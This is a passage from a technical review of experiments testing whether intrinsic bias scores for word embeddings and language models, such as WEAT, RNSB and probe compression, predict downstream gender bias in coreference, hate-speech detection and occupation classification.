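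With eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 percentage points more probability of high status than common ones, the largest difference of the eight. Yet its decisions about the two groups of applicants differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the study's preset limit for a negligible difference. Four other models also stayed below that limit. A model can therefore have a large association score and still treat the groups practically equally, at least when the applications contain relevant evidence about each person.

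## Experiments that raise and lower bias in word embeddings

To test whether lowering a bias score also reduces bias in coreference resolution, researchers make many more and less biased versions of one set of word vectors and train a coreference system on each. The vector algorithm and the system's design stay fixed, so the results differ only because of the alterations and the randomness of training.

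This method also provides more data. Word vectors take less compute to train than language models, so a researcher can make dozens of versions, including some more biased than any in use. The vectors in these experiments are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence.

A correlation across 40 altered copies of the same vectors may not hold across the vectors that people actually use. *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* (2019) makes a similar objection to an earlier study of vector quality, which produced its models by varying a single training setting. The wide range of bias among the altered copies will also tend to raise the correlation.

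### Altering the vectors in both directions

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. Word2vec learns a separate vector for each word. FastText also learns vectors for sequences of letters and combines them, so "childish" and "child" share some of these vectors. The team altered the bias of both in two ways.

Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To reduce bias, the team deleted some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and trained new vectors on the rest. To increase bias, they instead deleted sentences like "He was a talented housekeeper". They always removed less than 5% of the text so that the amount of training data stayed about the same.

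Attract-Repel adjusts word vectors after training, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart while keeping the vectors close to their original positions. To reduce bias, the researchers gave it stereotyped pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms, and pairs such as "she" and "analyst" as synonyms. Swapping the two lists increases bias.

The team avoided another popular method, removing a "gender direction" from the vectors, because earlier research had found that it leaves words in the same clusters as before. They expected it to lower WEAT without changing bias in applications. But when Zhao and colleagues used vectors debiased this way in their neural coreference system, the Type 1 WinoBias gap fell from 21.3 to 7.9 points. Both versions of the system were trained on text with names replaced by neutral codes. Although this is only one comparison, it is direct evidence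 that changing the vectors can change the gap.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues calculated the intrinsic score from three standard WEAT tests of gender bias. WEAT 6 compares career words with family words, WEAT 7 mathematics with the arts, and WEAT 8 science with the arts. To decide which words to alter, they merged the three tests' word lists, added each word's 100 nearest neighbours, and removed duplicates and odd terms. This left 200 to 400 words in each list.

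They then trained a neural coreference system on OntoNotes with each set of vectors, keeping the vectors fixed during training, and tested it on WinoBias. They computed the WinoBias gap separately for precision and recall.

They also trained systems to detect hate speech in tweets. In English, they compared performance on hate speech against men and against women, and in Spanish they tested for bias concerning women and migrants. The Spanish experiments needed new WEAT lists because the existing ones were literal translations in which the nouns for both science and art were almost all grammatically feminine. Words with the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, which would have distorted the score. There were 32 experiments in total, counting every combination of task, algorithm, WEAT test and performance gap.

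### A correlation for word2vec but not for fastText

If WEAT were a generally useful predictor, it would have shown a clear positive correlation in all 32 experiments. Coreference came closest, since with word2vec, WEAT had a moderate, statistically significant positive correlation with the WinoBias gap for both precision and recall. With fastText, WEAT had no significant correlation with the gap under any condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that fastText is harder to alter in a controlled way, because changing one word's vector also affects other words that share its letter sequences.

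The English hate-speech experiments showed no overall relationship, but for recall, the two methods of changing bias produced opposite relationships. A higher WEAT score went with a larger recall gap when the vectors were altered with Attract-Repel, and with a smaller gap when they were altered by dataset balancing. Even for a single task, the sign of the correlation depended on how the researchers had changed the bias, so developers cannot assume that lowering WEAT by editing the training text will have the same effect as lowering it by editing the finished vectors.

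Before any alteration, the system with fastText vectors was 10 points more precise on hate speech against men than on hate speech against women, while the system with word2vec vectors was 4 points less precise on hate speech against men.

In Spanish, neither kind of bias showed an overall positive correlation, and gender bias with fastText showed a moderate negative correlation for precision. The Spanish experiments are weaker evidence because they had fewer data points and the team had trouble producing an even spread of bias.

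*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* concludes that researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. They can either search for a combination of word lists, algorithm and alteration method that predicts bias in their application, or test the application directly, which may be no more work. This is sound advice for anyone who has an application to test, but the paper's title is too strong for the coreference results, because WEAT scores and coreference bias did correlate when the embeddings were word2vec.

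### Word lists taken from WinoBias

Katô and Miyao objected that the two measures being compared mostly captured different stereotypes. WEAT 7 tests whether the vectors link mathematics with men and the arts with women, while WinoBias concerns occupations such as doctor and secretary. Cao and colleagues had tried to correct the same kind of mismatch in their study of language models.

None of the words that the three WEAT tests compare is among the 40 WinoBias occupations. The career words in WEAT 6, for example, are "executive", "management", "professional", "corporation", "salary", "office", "business" and "career". This makes it hard to accept the view Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had held, that coreference was as well matched to WEAT as possible because both use common career words.

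Katô and Miyao therefore took their word lists from WinoBias. The target words were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute words were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For each set of lists, they made 45 versions of each algorithm's vectors, more than twice as many as in the earlier experiments. Twenty came from dataset balancing, with ten strengths in each direction, 24 came from Attract-Repel, with twelve settings in each direction, and one was the unaltered original.

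They also tested a second intrinsic score, RNSB. It trains a simple classifier to tell the male attribute words from the female ones and then applies it to the occupations. Write $f_m$ for the average probability of "female" that it gives to the stereotypically male jobs, and $f_f$ for the average it gives to the stereotypically female jobs. The score is

$$\frac{f_f - f_m}{f_f + f_m}.$$

For example, if the averages were 0.6 for the female jobs and 0.3 for the male jobs, the score would be 0.3 / 0.9, or 0.33. A negative score means the associations are the opposite of the stereotype.

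The results, as Spearman's coefficients, were:

| Downstream gap | Word lists | WEAT | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias, word2vec | From WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| WinoBias, fastText | From WinoBias | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| WinoBias, word2vec | Standard WEAT lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.11 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias, fastText | Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to −0.08 | −0.21 to 0.00 |
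| Hate speech, men and women | From hate-speech data | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |
| Hate speech, white and African-American English | From hate-speech data | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.15 to 0.29 |

The ranges for WinoBias cover both sentence types and the gaps in precision, recall and F1. Every WinoBias correlation was significant with the matched lists (p = 0.0002), but none was with the standard lists, where the smallest p-value was 0.13.

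RNSB predicted the WinoBias gap less well than WEAT, even with matched word lists. Vectors with similar RNSB scores had very different gaps, so Katô and Miyao consider RNSB unreliable for estimating the gap. One possible reason is that its classifier was trained on only four words.

Once the lists matched, WEAT tracked the gap as well with FastText as with word2vec. This weakens the suggestion that FastText's use of letter sequences caused the earlier failure, though those sequences may still make the vectors harder to alter.

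Matching did not work for hate speech. Katô and Miyao found the words most characteristic of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets and of each group, then chose from these by hand. The correlations remained small, and only one of the 24 was significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech depends on more than individual words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. In WinoBias, by contrast, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, and WEAT compares these same words. The hate-speech word lists were also poor. The words chosen to represent harmless tweets included "long", "national" and a dash, which do not form a clear concept.

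There may still be a faint effect. Katô and Miyao predicted that a system associating one group with hate would flag too many of its tweets, lowering precision and raising recall for that group. With the matched lists, WEAT's correlations with the precision and recall gaps had the predicted sign in all eight cases. Precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, so these are closer to four independent results than eight. Four correct signs would occur by chance about one time in 16.

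### Two explanations for the higher correlation

It is tempting to read the table as showing that WEAT predicts the WinoBias gap if one measures it with the right words. But Katô and Miyao changed two things at once. They used the standard lists, somewhat expanded, to alter one set of vectors and then measured WEAT on those vectors with the standard lists. For the other set, they used the WinoBias lists for both steps. The experiment therefore fills only two of four cells:

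| WEAT and the WinoBias gap | Measured with standard lists | Measured with WinoBias lists |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors altered with standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | Not reported |
| Vectors altered with WinoBias lists | Not reported | 0.83 to 0.91 |

Under the first explanation, the results differ because the standard lists miss the occupational bias that causes the gap, while the WinoBias lists capture it. Under the second, they differ because the embeddings were altered differently. Moving the vectors for "algebra" and "poetry" may barely affect how a system treats physicians and secretaries. If so, the gaps in the first row differed mainly because of random variation between training runs, and no score could have predicted them.

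Filling the two missing cells would help to separate these explanations and would take very little computation. Katô and Miyao already have the vectors, and they have the gaps from training 216 coreference systems, which took about 270 hours on a graphics processor. They would only have to compute WEAT again with the lists exchanged, and computing the original scores took about two hours. If the standard lists also predicted the gap among vectors altered with the WinoBias lists, the choice of words for the measurement would matter little. If the standard lists did not, but the WinoBias lists predicted the gap in both rows, the first explanation would be right.

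The earlier study weakly supports the second explanation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured WEAT with the standard lists and still found a moderate correlation for word2vec, which Katô and Miyao did not reproduce. The studies differ in several ways, including the correlation coefficient (Pearson's in the first, Spearman's in the second), the amount of training text, and how far they expanded the lists for altering the vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues added 100 neighbours for each word, whereas Katô and Miyao added only ten, to keep out unsuitable words such as "girly". The longer lists probably contained more occupations. "Housekeeper" and "analyst", which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use to illustrate their method, are both in WinoBias. If their alterations affected the WinoBias occupations, the gap would have changed even though the WEAT tests included none of them.

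A high correlation could also come largely from the design of the experiment. In each set of 45 vectors, the researchers had tried to lower the bias of 22 and raise the bias of 22. If WEAT and the WinoBias gap both separated these two groups perfectly, with the original in the middle, but were unrelated within each group, the expected Spearman coefficient would still be about 0.77. The observed values of 0.83 to 0.91 are higher, so the two measures are probably somewhat related within the groups too, but much of the correlation could arise because the alterations moved both measures in the intended direction. Reporting the correlation separately for the lowered and the raised vectors would show how closely the measures are related within each group.

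That fact is still better evidence of a causal link than any correlation among published models, because the researchers chose which vectors to alter and how. But WEAT measures only part of the change they made to the vectors. The hate-speech results for dataset balancing and Attract-Repel show that two ways of lowering WEAT can have opposite effects on an application.

### A WEAT score of zero and the gap that remained

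Katô and Miyao found that coreference systems trained on vectors with a WEAT score of 0 still favoured stereotyped answers, with an F1 gap of around 0.1, or 10 points. A score of 0 would appear to mean that the vectors give a system no reason to do this. They therefore warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, despite the strong correlation.

Two scores can correlate perfectly without reaching zero together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the gap in points always equals 10 + 20 × WEAT, so the correlation is 1. A developer who debiases her vectors until WEAT reaches 0 will report that she has removed the bias, but her system will still have a gap of 10 points. To close it, she would have to push WEAT down to −0.5, where the vectors associate physicians with women more strongly than they associate secretaries with women.

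Katô and Miyao had seen signs of this in an earlier experiment with 17 sets of word2vec vectors, published in Japanese as *単語埋め込みのバイアス評価における RNSBとWinoBiasとの相関関係の分析* (2023). Several of the vectors had negative WEAT scores, but the WinoBias gap was negative only once. The experiment used the original form of RNSB, which has no negative values and so cannot distinguish a stereotyped association from a reversed one. RNSB's correlations with the WinoBias gap ranged from −0.31 to −0.64. Katô and Miyao suspected that vectors with reversed associations were getting high RNSB scores while their WinoBias gaps kept shrinking, and they used a signed version of RNSB in the later study. With the standard lists, this removed the negative correlation but did not produce a positive one.

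Why does a gap remain at zero? The likeliest source is the text used to train the coreference system. Zhao and colleagues found that over 80% of the entities referred to mainly by gendered pronouns in OntoNotes were male, and that references to men were more than twice as likely to contain a job title. Their neural system allows a comparison of the two sources of bias:

| Change to the neural system | Type 1 gap, in points | Type 2 gap, in points |
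|---|---|---|
| None, apart from removing names | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Gender-swapped text added | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Both | 1.1 | 2.1 |

These figures are absolute differences, and for the 0.9 and 2.1 in the Type 2 column, the system scored slightly higher on the anti-stereotypical sentences. On Type 1, debiased vectors left a gap of 7.9 points, close to what Katô and Miyao found at a WEAT score of 0. Adding gender-swapped text to the training data removed most of that gap. Katô and Miyao trained a system of the same design on OntoNotes without swapping genders, so the gap they found probably also comes from the training text.

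If it does, the remaining gap would change with the training text, so a developer could not look up the WEAT score at which her system becomes fair. She would have to train several coreference systems to find that score, which would make WEAT unnecessary.

A WEAT score of 0 also does not show that a set of word vectors is unbiased. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the effect size can be 0 even when individual words are biased, because WEAT compares averages. Suppose one male-stereotyped job leans towards men by 0.2 and another leans towards women by 0.2, and the same is true of two female-stereotyped jobs. Both averages are 0, and so is WEAT, although none of the four words is neutral. These associations alone need not produce a stereotyped gap in coreference, since they point both ways.

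Psychologists have had a similar dispute over the Implicit Association Test, on which WEAT is modelled. *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice* re-examined published studies and found that people whose behaviour was neutral tended to have positive scores, so a positive score need not mean biased behaviour. Other psychologists defend zero as the test's neutral point. With WEAT and WinoBias, by contrast, neutral vectors went with biased behaviour.

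Similarly, the correlation between GEST and WinoBias scores does not show that a model with a neutral GEST score of 1 would also score 1 on WinoBias.

### Matched scores and what they can predict

When an intrinsic score and a downstream test use different words, a low correlation between them may only reflect that mismatch. Taking the score's words from the test removes the mismatch, but a high correlation may then provide little evidence about other words. With Katô and Miyao's matched WEAT score, which covers the 40 WinoBias occupations and four pronouns, researchers can estimate the gap for those occupations without training a coreference system. But WinoBias is useful only as a sample of how a system treats people in all kinds of jobs, and the experiment does not show whether the matched score would predict the treatment of people in other jobs, such as plumbers or midwives.

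Researchers could avoid the dilemma by matching the kind of stereotype but not the words. They could compute WEAT on half the occupations, ten male and ten female, and measure the gap on sentences that mention only the other 20. Each WinoBias sentence mentions two jobs, so if the jobs are paired evenly, about a quarter of the 3,160 sentences, or nearly 800, would qualify. Researchers would have to alter all the occupations in the same way, or use vectors that differ naturally. A strong correlation would show that the score measures occupational stereotypes in general. If the correlation disappeared, the matched result would have little practical use.

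A weakness of the matched WEAT result is that WEAT and the coreference gap used the same words, although their methods differed. The GEST check had the opposite weakness, since its two scores shared a method but had mostly different content. A developer who relies on an intrinsic score needs it to predict a trained system's behaviour on words that the score did not include. The standard WEAT lists come closest to testing this, and they gave a moderate correlation for word2vec in one study and none in the other.

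### From static vectors to current models

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argued that their negative result would probably extend to larger models. They reasoned that if the scores do not correlate for simple vectors, adding layers and settings is unlikely to help. They also thought fastText's erratic results were a bad sign for larger models, which all split words into parts as fastText does. Katô and Miyao's results undercut both arguments, because the scores correlated strongly for simple vectors, including fastText, once the word lists matched.

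The strong correlation does not carry over to larger models either. The vectors in these experiments were fixed, so any bias in the vectors for "he" and "physician" passed directly into the coreference system, which had fewer than two million trainable parameters of its own. A language model instead computes a new vector for each word in each sentence, and fine-tuning can change how it does so. Katô and Miyao say that their results do not apply directly to large language models.

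Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) also note in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* that the early studies used static vectors and tasks such as coreference, which differ a good deal from using a language model to make decisions about people. The way people use a model may matter too. Sivakumar and colleagues found that bias can carry over from a pre-trained model when people prompt it, although earlier work had mostly failed to show this for fine-tuning.

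Researchers still need to check which words a score uses, which words an experiment altered and where zero falls on each scale. These checks concern experimental design, so they apply to models of any size.

Researchers can also create data points by varying the bias of a language model. In *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) compare intrinsic scores by simulating pre-training at different levels of bias. For GEST, a researcher could take one masked model, continue training it on texts with more or fewer stereotyped sentences, and build a coreference system on each version. If the GEST score and the coreference gap rose and fell together, differences in model size or family could not explain the relationship.

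## Experiments that debias a model during or before fine-tuning

The experiments on altered word vectors tested whether lowering one bias measure also lowers the other, but only for vectors that stay fixed while a coreference system trains. With a language model, researchers can alter either the fine-tuning data or the model itself before fine-tuning.

### Changing the fine-tuning data

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, built coreference systems on RoBERTa and trained them on four versions of OntoNotes: the original text, the text with names anonymised, the text with a gender-swapped copy added, and the text with both changes. They trained ten systems on each version, with different random seeds, and measured the F1 gap on both types of WinoBias sentences.

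Their main intrinsic score is compression, which measures how easily a simple classifier, called a probe, can extract gender from the model's representations. Suppose you want to send someone the stereotypical gender of 1,000 occupation words, and the receiver already has the model's vectors for those words. If the vectors carry no information about gender, the message takes 1,000 bits, one per word. If a probe can predict most of the genders from the vectors, you need fewer bits, because you mainly have to correct its mistakes. Compression is the length of the message without the probe divided by its length with the probe, so a value of 2 means the probe halves the message's length.

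To stop the probe from memorising the answers, the researchers trained it on a small part of the data, tested it on data it had not seen, and repeated this with larger and larger parts. The data were occupation words from WinoBias sentences with the pronoun hidden, and the researchers introduced the occupations gradually so that some were always new to the probe.

The second intrinsic score was CEAT, the contextual version of WEAT. They computed it using career words, family words, and male and female names in sentences from Reddit.

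| Fine-tuning data | Compression | CEAT | F1 gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 0.35 | 6.63 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 | 0.31 | 7.26 |
| Gender-swapped text added | 1.50 | 0.27 | 2.30 |
| Both | 1.54 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

Adding gender-swapped text lowered all three measures and cut the gap by about two-thirds. The systems also became slightly better at ordinary coreference (their F1 on OntoNotes rose from 76.4 to 77.2), so a general decline in performance does not explain the smaller gap. Anonymising names on its own raised compression a little and did not change the gap significantly.

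Across the runs, compression correlated with the F1 gap at 0.91 and CEAT at 0.50 (both recomputed from the published r² values of 0.821 and 0.246). Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression is the more reliable indicator. They suggest this is partly because they measured compression on the WinoBias sentences themselves but CEAT on unrelated text. This fits Katô and Miyao's results with matched word lists.

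This does not mean that compression could replace a coreference test, because Orgad and colleagues measured it on RoBERTa after fine-tuning, when they already had the trained systems. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa's compression was 0.96, which means that the probe did not help predict the stereotypical gender of new occupations. Fine-tuning for coreference doubled that figure. A developer who scored only the original model would have had a single score, 0.96, for systems whose average gaps later ranged from 2.30 to 7.26 points.

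### Forty runs in four clusters

The 40 runs form four clusters, one per training condition, so they are not 40 independent tests of the relationship. Two clusters lie close together at the top of the range and two at the bottom. The high correlation could therefore come almost entirely from the difference between systems trained with and without gender-swapped text.

Even if compression and the gap were unrelated among the ten systems within each condition, the differences between the four conditions' averages would still produce an r² of about 0.80, almost the same as the observed 0.82. A correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 within conditions would account for the remainder. These figures are recomputed from the published means and standard deviations, so they are approximate.

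The result is still useful to someone who wants to know whether changing the training data has affected the model's representations as well as its answers. But it gives little reason to think that compression could identify the least biased of several systems trained in the same way. It is also unclear whether compression would track the gap under other kinds of debiasing, since there were only four conditions and two of them shared the feature that made the difference.

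### Superficial debiasing

A system can lose its measured bias while the language model inside it keeps the associations that caused the bias. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. To detect it, they froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa and retrained only the part of the system on top of it, using the original biased data. If the debiasing had changed RoBERTa itself, the measured bias should stay small after retraining.

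In the gender-swapped condition, the gap rose from 2.30 to 3.67 points. Systems that had never been debiased had a gap of 6.07 after the same retraining, so the bias returned only partly. With both gender-swapping and anonymisation, the gap rose from 2.42 to 2.86. Most of the improvement in coreference was therefore in RoBERTa's representations. Compression had indicated this but did not predict how much bias would return. The two conditions had nearly equal compression (1.50 and 1.54), yet the gap grew about three times as much with gender-swapping alone.

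The clearest case of superficial debiasing came from a second task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, the researchers computed how much more often the system identified the occupation correctly for women than for men, and then correlated these differences with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the system's errors follow the stereotypes in the training data. The correlation fell from 0.76 without debiasing to 0.32 when the researchers dropped biographies until each occupation had as many men as women, but compression did not change significantly (4.12 and 3.57). After they retrained the top layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70.

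They also trained only the top layer, on balanced data, and left the original RoBERTa unchanged. The value was 0.16, compared with 0.84 for a top layer trained on the original data. No intrinsic score of RoBERTa could have reflected this improvement, because RoBERTa was the same in both cases.

These results count against treating the downstream measure as decisive. The balanced system's errors correctly indicate that the bias is mostly gone from that system, but it could return if someone reused the language model for another task. Compression is a partial indicator of this risk. Which measure matters more depends on whether people will use the finished system as it is or build on its language model.

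However, high compression is not always a sign of bias. In the biographies, the probe predicted the gender of the person described, which a model can legitimately infer from a pronoun such as "she". The harm comes from using that information to predict her occupation. In the WinoBias sentences, the pronoun was hidden and the probe predicted the stereotype attached to a job, which is much closer to what people mean by bias.

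*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in current models, in which training them to behave fairly mostly suppresses biased representations instead of removing them. Directly changing the models' internal activations showed that the suppressed representations could still alter decisions, though mainly in one demographic direction. Tests of the models' ordinary answers would have missed this.

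### The same probe on different data

If compression does well partly because it uses the task's own data, its correlation should weaken when it is computed on other data. Orgad and Belinkov tested this by computing compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies, keeping the same occupation systems and downstream measures.

The main example uses the "sufficiency gap", which measures whether a prediction means the same thing for both genders. If the system labels a group of people as teachers, the mix of true occupations should be the same among the women as among the whole group. After the top layer had been retrained, the r² with this gap was 0.567 for compression measured on the biographies and 0.025 for compression measured on WinoBias. These correspond to correlations of about 0.75 and 0.16 in magnitude (recomputed).

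The first figure is the highest r² among nine downstream measures. On the biographies, the r² for the other eight ranged from 0.046 to 0.449, and the r² for the sufficiency gap was only 0.202 before retraining. But the drop does not depend on choosing the highest figure, because none of the nine exceeded 0.030 when compression was measured on WinoBias.

Orgad and Belinkov conclude that an intrinsic score should use data closely related to the task. But swapping the data may also have changed what the probe predicted. If they probed WinoBias as in the earlier study, the probe was predicting the stereotypical gender of a job instead of the actual gender of a person. Either way, a developer cannot assume that an intrinsic score validated on one set of sentences will work on another. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose score such as GEST, whose sentences are meant to be informative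 about tasks that use quite different text.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

Developers who fine-tune a debiased language model in the hope of a fairer system assume that stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested it by changing RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning and measuring the effects afterwards.

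One of their tasks was again to predict occupations from biographies with the pronouns removed. The intrinsic score extended Kurita and colleagues' pronoun score and was computed for each of 28 occupations. For each occupation, the downstream measure compared how often the system correctly identified it for women and for men. The other task was to detect toxic comments, and the downstream measure was how often the system wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people.

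In the unmodified model, the intrinsic and downstream scores correlated at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across 50 terms for social groups. These correlations compare occupations or terms within one model, not different models. If transfer caused these correlations, lowering the intrinsic bias should have lowered the downstream bias.

The team used SentDebias, which finds the directions in which a model's vectors differ by gender and subtracts them. For occupations, this reduced the pronoun score as intended but hardly changed the downstream differences. The system still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. Across occupations, the downstream bias with the strongest debiasing correlated at 0.96 with the bias without debiasing. The correlation would be just as high if every difference had been halved, but the published plot shows that their sizes also stayed roughly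 the same.

Removing pre-training altogether also had little effect on downstream bias. A model that started from random weights had none of the stereotypes RoBERTa had learned in pre-training, yet after fine-tuning its downstream biases correlated at 0.93 with those of the normal model. The biographies evidently contain enough stereotypes for a model to learn the same pattern from them alone.

The team then used a regression to separate the two sources of bias. In simplified form, it is

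$$\log(\text{recognition ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{pronoun score} + \beta_2 \times \text{share of women},$$

where the recognition ratio is the rate at which the system recognises women in an occupation divided by the rate for men, and the share of women comes from the fine-tuning biographies. Without the share of women in the equation, $\beta_1$ was 0.043 for the unmodified model. With it, $\beta_1$ became −0.068, and $\beta_2$ was 0.485. So the original positive relationship disappeared once the regression took the fine-tuning data into account.

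Steed and colleagues say that the fine-tuning data explain most of the correlation in both tasks. Their appendix does not support this for toxicity, because the coefficient for intrinsic bias was 0.57 without the fine-tuning data in the regression and 0.59 with them. The fine-tuning data had a separate, larger effect but did not explain the link between the two scores. For toxicity, removing pre-training or adding noise to the model's vectors also modestly reduced the median bias, though not the largest biases. The hypothesis therefore fails much more clearly for occupations than for toxicity.

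Pre-training also affected how the systems responded to changes in the fine-tuning data. When the team removed every comment mentioning the social groups, the pre-trained model kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93), while the model without pre-training lost it (0.09).

### Did SentDebias remove the bias?

A null result downstream could mean that bias does not transfer, or that the debiasing had not really removed it. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, suspect the second. They applied three debiasing methods to large versions of BERT and ALBERT and found that intrinsic scores can give conflicting results on whether a method has worked. For BERT, SentDebias improved the pronoun score but worsened a WEAT-type score, while Context-debias did the opposite.

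Tokpo and colleagues criticise Steed and colleagues for combining the pronoun score with SentDebias, which changes the vectors that come out of the model's inner layers but not the layers themselves. They argue that SentDebias mainly removes the difference between "he" and "she", which makes the pronoun score low whatever the model has learned about surgeons. However, SentDebias still scored best when they reversed the score so that the model had to predict the occupation from the gender, which weakens their objection somewhat.

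They also trained a probe on words such as "woman" and "man", applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer", and found that significant gender information remained after debiasing. None of the three methods on its own consistently changed bias in the two text-classification tasks they studied.

The criticism does not apply to the experiment with random weights, which is the strongest evidence in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that biographies can produce the bias by themselves. But that experiment does not show that the biographies are the only source of bias in a pre-trained model. Removing the associations more thoroughly might still reduce the bias, and more recent work has tried this on larger models.

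### Debiasing larger models

Arzaghi and colleagues debiased Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini by further training. Their intrinsic test uses questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compares the model's probabilities for "women" and "men". The training pushes each pair of probabilities closer together, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on neutral prompts. They then fine-tuned the original and the debiased models to predict income, employment and credit risk from descriptions of people.

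| Model | Intrinsic gap before | Intrinsic gap after | Reduction (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 89% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 85% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 93% |

The downstream gains were much smaller. For income and employment, the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions fell by 2% to 17%, and the difference in error rates by 4% to 11% (recomputed). Results on the small credit dataset were erratic, and for Llama the difference in positive prediction rates more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118.

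Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons between the fine-tuned models and worsened in four. It improved in eight of nine comparisons for positive predictions and eight of nine for error rates (sign test, p = 0.019 for each), and in seven of nine for accuracy (p = 0.089). These tests are one-sided and treat the nine comparisons as independent, although the comparisons involve only three language models. Still, this is better evidence for bias transfer than Steed and colleagues found for occupations. It suggests that lowering an intrinsic score can help, but that the size of the reduction is a poor predictor of the size of the benefit. Arzaghi and colleagues write that they have not established a "direct or monotonic relationship" between the two.

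*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also supports some transfer. A debiasing adjustment learned on the base versions of Llama and Mistral also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. The paper's conclusion that developers will not need to debias each fine-tuned model goes too far, because general instruction tuning is a milder test than fine-tuning on data that contain the stereotypes one wants to remove.

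Neither study measured coreference, but *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) did. It compared its own debiasing methods with eleven others on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-27B, scoring sentence preferences with CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and coreference with WinoBias and Winogender. The most successful of its methods had the model revise its first answer using steps adapted from psychology, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype. Fine-tuning alone on examples of these steps reduced bias less. Revision can reduce bias without changing the model's weights, so a score taken from the model's internal vectors would miss the improvement, as it would have with the frozen RoBERTa.

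Raj and colleagues summarise each method by its average rank over five benchmarks. This average does not show whether the methods that reduced stereotyped sentence preferences also reduced the WinoBias gap. The comparison is worth making because it would correlate *changes* in the two measures across a dozen or more interventions on the same model.

*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared two ordinary Gemma models with VaultGemma 1B, which was trained with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of any single training example. VaultGemma was less biased on tests that compare the probabilities of sentences, including a version of WinoBias, but not reliably less biased when it wrote text, classified people or answered questions.

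Because the three models were trained separately, differential privacy may not be the cause. The noise it adds may also have made VaultGemma less responsive to context in general, which would lower every probability-based score. The result still illustrates a risk for the GEST check, because two probability-based scores can fall together without a corresponding change in the model's behavior.

### Why a correlated score can fail to track an intervention

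A simple model shows how a score can correlate at 0.95 with a downstream gap and still be useless for judging a debiasing method. Let $U$ be the strength of the stereotypes that a language model has learned. Suppose the intrinsic score $I$ and the downstream gap $E$ both depend on it, and each also depends on something of its own:

$$I = U + a, \qquad E = U + b.$$

Here $a$ might be the model's habits with a particular sentence template, and $b$ the stereotypes in the fine-tuning data. If $a$, $b$ and $U$ vary independently across models, and $a$ and $b$ have the same variance, then

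$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(U)}{\operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(a)}.$$

In a hypothetical case where the variance of $a$ is one-twentieth of the variance of $U$, r is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. The correlation is high because the models differ mostly in $U$. A debiasing method that lowers $U$ will lower both the intrinsic score and the gap. A method that lowers only $a$ can reduce the intrinsic score by any amount without changing the gap, and one that lowers only $b$ will reduce the gap without changing the score.

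Debiasing methods are particularly likely to act on $a$, because researchers often develop them by checking whether an intrinsic score goes down, and it is easier to change how a model responds to one kind of sentence than to change everything it has learned about gender. If Tokpo and colleagues are right, SentDebias changed the pronoun score in roughly this way. Training on the fine-tuning data can also restore some of what a method removed, so even a real reduction in $U$ may not last.

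The same caution applies to causes inferred from a regression. In Steed and colleagues' study, the share of women in the fine-tuning biographies was the best predictor of downstream bias for occupations. But when they balanced the numbers of men and women, the pattern of bias hardly changed (the correlation between bias before and after balancing was 0.94). They suggest that the share of women is only a proxy for how the biographies describe people. Orgad and colleagues did reduce bias by balancing, but their biographies still contained pronouns, so balancing may have worked by stopping the system from relying on "he" and "she".

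For GEST, the correlation of 0.95 across eleven masked models does not show which part of the score a debiasing method would change. A developer could train a model on the GEST sentences until the odds of "he" versus "she" were the same after "I am emotional" as after "I've never been afraid of anything". The model's GEST score would then be close to 1, but the model might still link "he" to the physician and "she" to the secretary after fine-tuning for coreference.

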